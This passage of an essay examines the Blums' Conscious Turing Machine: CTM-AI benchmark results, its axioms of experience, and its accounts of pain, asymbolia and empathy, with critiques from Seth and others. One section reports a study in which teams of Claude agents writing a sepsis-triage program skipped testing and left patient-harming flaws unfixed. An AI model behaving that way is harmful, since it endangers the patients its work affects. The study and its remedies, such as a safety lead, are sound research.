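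The Blums thought a manager could not find the right helpers among millions of processors, but the benchmarks don't test this kind of search. For StableToolBench, a retrieval program chose about six relevant tools for each task before CTM-AI started. For the other three benchmarks, the researchers chose the processors.

They did test larger groups of processors on StableToolBench. The average completion rate rose from 41.8% with one processor to 62.3% with 32, but going from 16 to 32 added only one point and nearly doubled the number of calls, from 58 to 108. That average gives equal weight to three groups of tasks of different sizes. If every task counts equally, the rate falls slightly, from 60.1% with 16 processors to 59.5% with 32.

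A run with 512 processors took about 1,022 calls and 931,000 tokens for a single query. Yu and colleagues present it only as evidence that such a run is possible. At the same number of tokens per processor, a CTM with ten million processors would use about 18 billion tokens per query.

One of their failures shows how an open request for help can go wrong. In a clip from UR-FUNNY, the video did not show the speaker's face. From the second round onwards, every processor sent out a query about the facial expression. None could supply it, but the system kept forming links to find the missing information and got the question wrong. A manager might have detected that the team was stuck, but only if it could recognise that the information did not exist.

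Replacing one processor produced their most encouraging result for the Blums' approach. When OpenAI's stronger o3 model read the transcripts and the other processors stayed the same, the MUStARD score rose from 72.2 to 78.1, higher than o3 achieved alone. The new processor won only 22.5% of the draws. It helped partly by sending the others more precise questions, such as whether a character rolled his eyes. So a developer can improve a CTM one part at a time, which is harder to do with a single network.

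### When nobody is responsible

A team can complete its tasks and still behave worse than one agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

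In the basic team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer could not have predicted either result from how the model behaved on its own.

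Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it if they did. In a statistical analysis across the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

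Having a manager did not prevent this, and neither did having programmers report safety concerns to the manager. Decentralised remedies were no more dependable. A group chat, in which every agent receives every message as in the CTM's broadcast, helped some models on the sepsis task but not reliably. Telling all the programmers that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

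The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole team and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis experiment, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points over the basic team, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the specification alone. A similar arrangement, with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, worked for teams writing consulting proposals with Opus 4.1.

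These teams were not CTMs, and all ran on Claude models, so the study is only indirect evidence about the Blums' design. But the CTM has the conditions in which the problem arose. Its processors decide for themselves whether to respond to a request, and each is an expert on its own part of the work. A processor that notices a danger can bid high for the stage to broadcast a warning to all the others. However, no processor has the job of checking the whole system or the authority to correct another's work. A developer could add a processor with both, which would amount to a manager for safety, even if the other processors still divided the tasks among themselves.

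## How the paper and its claims about machine feeling were received

Hardly anyone but the Blums has taken up the paper's argument about general intelligence. In late November 2026, the journal's page for the article showed 9,113 accesses and no citations. That count misses at least one citation, in the Blums' own *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, which cites the article only for the point that the competition can bring in helpful processors when nobody knows which ones they are. Both Blums also co-authored CTM-AI, the working system that outscored teams with managers.

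Writers on artificial consciousness have occasionally mentioned the Blums' 2023 paper, in one case simply as one of five works that illustrate growing interest in the subject. There is very little independent discussion of its request for help, its case against a central executive or its comparison with one large network.

The CTM is better known than the 2023 paper. PNAS published a commentary by Oliveira on the Blums' 2022 article, and MindBlog's *The Conscious Turing Machine* (2022) pointed readers to both, although the blogger expected the model to take "considerable effort" to understand. Closer to Truth's *Blums’ Conscious Turing Machine* lists the model among materialist theories that treat the mind as computation. *A Categorical Model of General Consciousness*, a 2025 paper, uses the CTM as an example of a computable model of consciousness, but presents it as a description of neurons,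 which the Blums have repeatedly written is incorrect.

The most favourable description comes from the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who, according to Blum and Blum, calls the CTM a "minimal unifying model", roughly one that keeps only the essentials and shows what rival theories have in common. They cite a 2020 paper of his and a personal communication. Someone could accept this judgement of the model's usefulness to researchers and still doubt that the machine would feel anything.

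The Blums promised a monograph in 2023, but the version of the later paper available in May 2026 still lists it as forthcoming in 2026. The delay matters because they rely on the monograph to show that the machine works without a central executive and to provide the algorithm by which processors first assign values to their chunks.

### From "merely definitions" to "inevitable"

Near the beginning of the 2023 paper, the Blums call their definitions "merely definitions", but in the last paragraph they expect robots with CTM-like brains to have "feelings of consciousness". They are much less cautious in the later paper, where they contend that a machine of the right kind can have subjective consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that machine, as there is for a person or a bat. They also contend that such machines are inevitable.

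The word "inevitable" assumes that consciousness is computational. The episode notes to PRISM's *Lenore Blum*, a podcast interview by the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, describe the Blums as "betting" that it is. If they are right, and if somebody can specify the computations mathematically, then engineers can build them. The argument therefore has to be about whether consciousness is computational.

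Blum and Blum support their claim by pointing out that the CTM can be built and has features that many leading theories associate with consciousness. Its broadcast matches global workspace theory, its model of itself matches Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, and its cycles of prediction and correction match predictive processing. They add that they do not claim these theories' supporters agree with them about machines.

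The CTM's match with integrated information theory is weaker than it looks. The theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, measures consciousness by a quantity called Phi, which depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another. Blum and Blum write that the CTM's feedback and interconnections contribute to a high Phi. But Tononi and his collaborator Christof Koch apply the measure to the physical hardware, and they conclude that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness whatever program it runs. By their theory, a CTM running on ordinary chips would also have almost none.

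### The two axioms

Blum and Blum now state their assumptions about experience as two axioms. Axiom 1 is that when all the processors receive a broadcast at the same moment, this evokes a single, unified experience in the CTM. Working Axiom 2 is that when the CTM "unpacks" a chunk, this evokes a unique subjective experience, whose strength and pleasantness or unpleasantness depend on the value the processor gave the chunk.

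Each word of Brainish is a pair of numbers, a processor's address and a time, that points to an earlier broadcast. These are the same pointers that let one chunk lead to a whole proof. A processor unpacks a word by finding the chunk it points to in the processor's own memory and reading that chunk. It unpacks a whole chunk by doing this for every word in the gist. The CTM as a whole unpacks the chunk if all its processors do so within the same tick, which they must do if the size of the chunk's value exceeds a set threshold.

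Suppose a chunk describes a rose with words for red, a sweet smell and a silky touch. The processors look up the earlier chunks where those words originated, and the CTM then has an experience that fuses the three sensations. Blum and Blum call this conscious awareness. A broadcast that the processors receive but do not all unpack gets only conscious attention.

The Blums derive a theorem from the axioms that a unique and unified subjective experience occurs whenever the CTM becomes consciously aware of a chunk. In their two-sentence proof, awareness consists of receiving the chunk and unpacking it, Axiom 1 supplies the unity, and Axiom 2 supplies the experience.

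The proof is valid, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts the axioms, because experience enters the theory only through them. If Axiom 2 were false, the processors would still look up the same chunks and send the same commands to the robot's limbs. Blum and Blum use the word "zombie" for a CTM whose broadcasting station is switched off and that relies on its links. The zombie that troubles philosophers is a machine with every part working but no experience, which the axioms exclude by assumption.

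Blum and Blum also leave open what the experiences are like. Some chunks have an empty gist, with nothing to look up, and the Blums write only that unpacking one evokes a primal experience, "whatever it might be". All later experiences are built from these primal experiences. On this account, any two experiences differ because any two chunks differ in their address or time. But the Blums acknowledge that they have not yet defined a measure of similarity. Without one, the theory does not explain why two pangs of hunger a second apart would feel more alike than a pang of hunger and the colour red.

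The requirement that every processor unpack the chunk is strict. With 2²⁴ processors, even if each failed only once in ten million broadcasts, an average of 1.7 would fail each time. If the failures were independent, all the processors would succeed in only about 19% of broadcasts, and the machine would not be conscious of the rest. A brain tolerates far more damage than that. The Blums could require only most of the processors to unpack a chunk, but they would then have to explain why experience begins at one proportion and not another.

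The CTM comes to regard itself as conscious through a further step. If a processor reports that the CTM is becoming more consciously aware, and the other processors receive and unpack the report, the Model-of-the-World processor adds the label CONSCIOUS to the CTM's sketch of itself. When the CTM later unpacks a chunk containing this labelled sketch, it feels that it is conscious. Any program can store the word "conscious" beside its own name, so the label is evidence of feeling only if Axiom 2 is true.

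### Pain and pain asymbolia

The Blums treat pain as the hardest test, since it is hard to imagine a robot really suffering rather than acting as if it did. Their account starts at the machine's birth, when a processor that monitors oxygen detects a shortage. It submits chunks with an empty gist and an increasingly negative value until one of them reaches the stage. The other processors have built-in instructions to make negative values less negative but no information about how, so they try everything, and the limbs flail and the voice cries out. The cry opens the lungs, the oxygen processor's value returns to normal, and the machine learns that crying helps.

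The pointer to that first alarm becomes the machine's first word for pain, and later pains build on it. When a young CTM skins its knee, the experience includes traces of earlier pains and adds a new word for this one.

Blum and Blum distinguish knowing about a pain from suffering it. People with pain asymbolia can recognise and describe a pain but don't mind it, and they fail to protect themselves properly. In the CTM, suffering requires two labels on the sketch of the injured part:

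| Labels on the knee | Result in the CTM |
|---|---|
| SELF and PAIN | It suffers |
| SELF without PAIN | Asymbolia: the knee is its own but does not hurt |
| PAIN without SELF | Asymbolia: the pain seems to belong to someone else |

The philosophers Nikola Grahek and Colin Klein had proposed versions of the second and third rows as competing explanations of pain asymbolia. Blum and Blum predict that both explanations are right and that there are two kinds of asymbolia. Researchers could test this by checking whether patients fall into two groups. If they do, that would support the idea that brains tag sensations in two separate ways, but it would not show that a machine with the same tags suffers.

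The Blums also predict that electroconvulsive therapy will be as useful for mania as for depression. This prediction is less impressive because psychiatrists already use the therapy for severe mania. The Blums also write that children born with pain asymbolia rarely live past age three, but asymbolia usually results from brain damage later in life. Children born unable to feel pain have a different condition, congenital insensitivity to pain, and many of them reach adulthood.

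According to PRISM's notes, Lenore Blum thinks asymbolia suggests that a conscious AI must be able to suffer in order to function. The Blums argue similarly in the later paper that a CTM without the feeling of pain would not be compelled to look after itself. But under the machine's definitions, every processor that receives a negative chunk must spend part of its free time making the value less negative, in proportion to the value's size, whether or not it unpacks the chunk. A designer could set the threshold for compulsory unpacking very high, and the processors would still respond to damage. By the Blums' own axioms, such a machine could protect itself with little or no suffering.

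### Whether feeling leads to empathy

In the last paragraph of the 2023 paper, Blum and Blum write that robots with feelings of consciousness will "hence be more likely to experience empathy". They give no argument for this inference in the paper or in their March preprint, which contains the same sentence.

Empathy seems to require an experience of one's own to compare with another's, and a machine that feels pain has that. It would also have to recognise that somebody else is in pain, be moved by it, and want to help. People who feel pain can still be indifferent to other people's pain, or even enjoy it.

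The later theory implies both that a CTM would share another's pain and that it would not. Suppose a CTM sees an injured child and broadcasts a chunk that describes the child as in pain. Under Axiom 2, unpacking the word for pain evokes the CTM's own earlier pain, so it would to some degree share the child's. But in the theory's explanation of asymbolia, a sketch labeled PAIN but not SELF is supposed to cause no suffering, and the child's sketch is labeled that way. Blum and Blum would have to give up one of these conclusions or add a rule to distinguish the two cases.

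Even shared pain would not guarantee help. What the CTM does about the child depends on the value that a processor gives the chunk. If the value is negative, the other processors will try to make it less so, and looking away might achieve this as well as helping would. If the child belongs to a rival, the processor might give the news a positive value. The machine's temperament matters too. The competition can score each chunk by

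|v| + d × v,

where v is its value and d, the "disposition", is a constant between −1 and +1. At d = +1, a chunk with a value of −5 scores 5 − 5 = 0, so bad news never reaches the stage while there is any good news to broadcast. Blum and Blum call such a machine manic. It could not pay conscious attention to the child's pain at all.

The opposite setting, d = −1, bears on the Blums' other closing claim, that people must understand pain to avoid inflicting suffering on "our planet's co-inhabitants". At this setting, only negative chunks reach the stage, and the Blums call this a "horrible state" with no way out except a reboot. If their axioms are true, an engineer could cause lasting misery by setting one number badly. This risk is a good reason to study the question before building such machines, even without certainty that the axioms are true. It also makes the claim about empathy an odd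 recommendation, because a robot that could share a person's pain could itself suffer.

### The objection from living systems

The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the view that consciousness is computational. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on being alive. He does not claim to have settled the question, since researchers still disagree about what is sufficient for consciousness.

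He argues partly from the difference between brains and computers. The same program can run on many different machines because engineers keep software separate from hardware. The brain did not evolve with such a separation. A neuron's signalling is tied to its chemistry and to keeping the cell alive, so it is unclear which of its activities a program could safely leave out. Simulating a process does not always reproduce it. A computer model of a storm does not make anything wet, and a model of a brain would be conscious only if consciousness is itself a form of computation.

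Seth also explains what he thinks life contributes to consciousness. He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its incoming signals and corrects its errors. In his view, the most basic predictions are about the inside of the body, and they serve to keep quantities such as temperature and blood oxygen within survivable limits. He thinks emotion and the sense of being a self are what this regulation feels like. The regulation extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves from the materials they take in.

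Blum and Blum mention Seth's view in one sentence and do not answer it, but their model contains the beginnings of a reply. The CTM is meant to have a robot body, and alarms from its fuel, temperature and oxygen gauges give rise to its first feelings. The Blums compare this with the work of the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who also traces feeling to the regulation of the body. Another sceptic, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, holds that consciousness requires a living organism, and has described how it might have evolved in warm-blooded animals. The Blums rewrote part of his chapter with a CTM in the animal's place and sent it to him. He replied that it would be great "if we could meld these theories".

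Both sides agree that feeling has a lot to do with keeping a body going, but they disagree about whether a machine can have the relevant kind of need. In the CTM, hunger is a negative number from a fuel gauge and a set of instructions for raising that number. For Seth, an organism's need is real because the organism must constantly remake itself to avoid falling apart. A robot that runs out of fuel can sit on a shelf for a year and start again, but one that had to repair and rebuild itself to survive would be closer to what Seth has in mind. He accepts that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more lifelike, while the Blums do not think it has to wait for such machines.

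A separate challenge to the Blums' bet, which does not depend on life, comes from Gidon, Aru and Larkum's *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025). They simulated a tiny visual system with two input nodes and five neurons. Green light switched on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the neurons' voltages under green light, then played them back through a device that injects current only when a neuron departs from the recording. Under red light, the device supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green.

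The puzzle arises when the green light is shown again with the device on. The neurons already match the recording, so the device injects nothing and leaves their activity unchanged. Yet the system can no longer respond differently to red, so it no longer performs the original computation. If consciousness depends on computation, the experience should change or disappear even though the neurons' activity is the same. Gidon and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that computation produces consciousness.

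A defender of the computational view can answer that a system's computation includes what it would do in other circumstances, and that attaching the device changes what the system would do, even when the device injects no current. This is consistent, but it makes an experience depend on a device that is doing nothing at the time. The Blums would face the same choice if somebody recorded and replayed every processor's activity during a broadcast. They write that simulations that modify the CTM's key internal structures would not, in general, experience what the CTM does. Axiom 2 does not specify whether a processor replaying a look-up still counts as unpacking a chunk.
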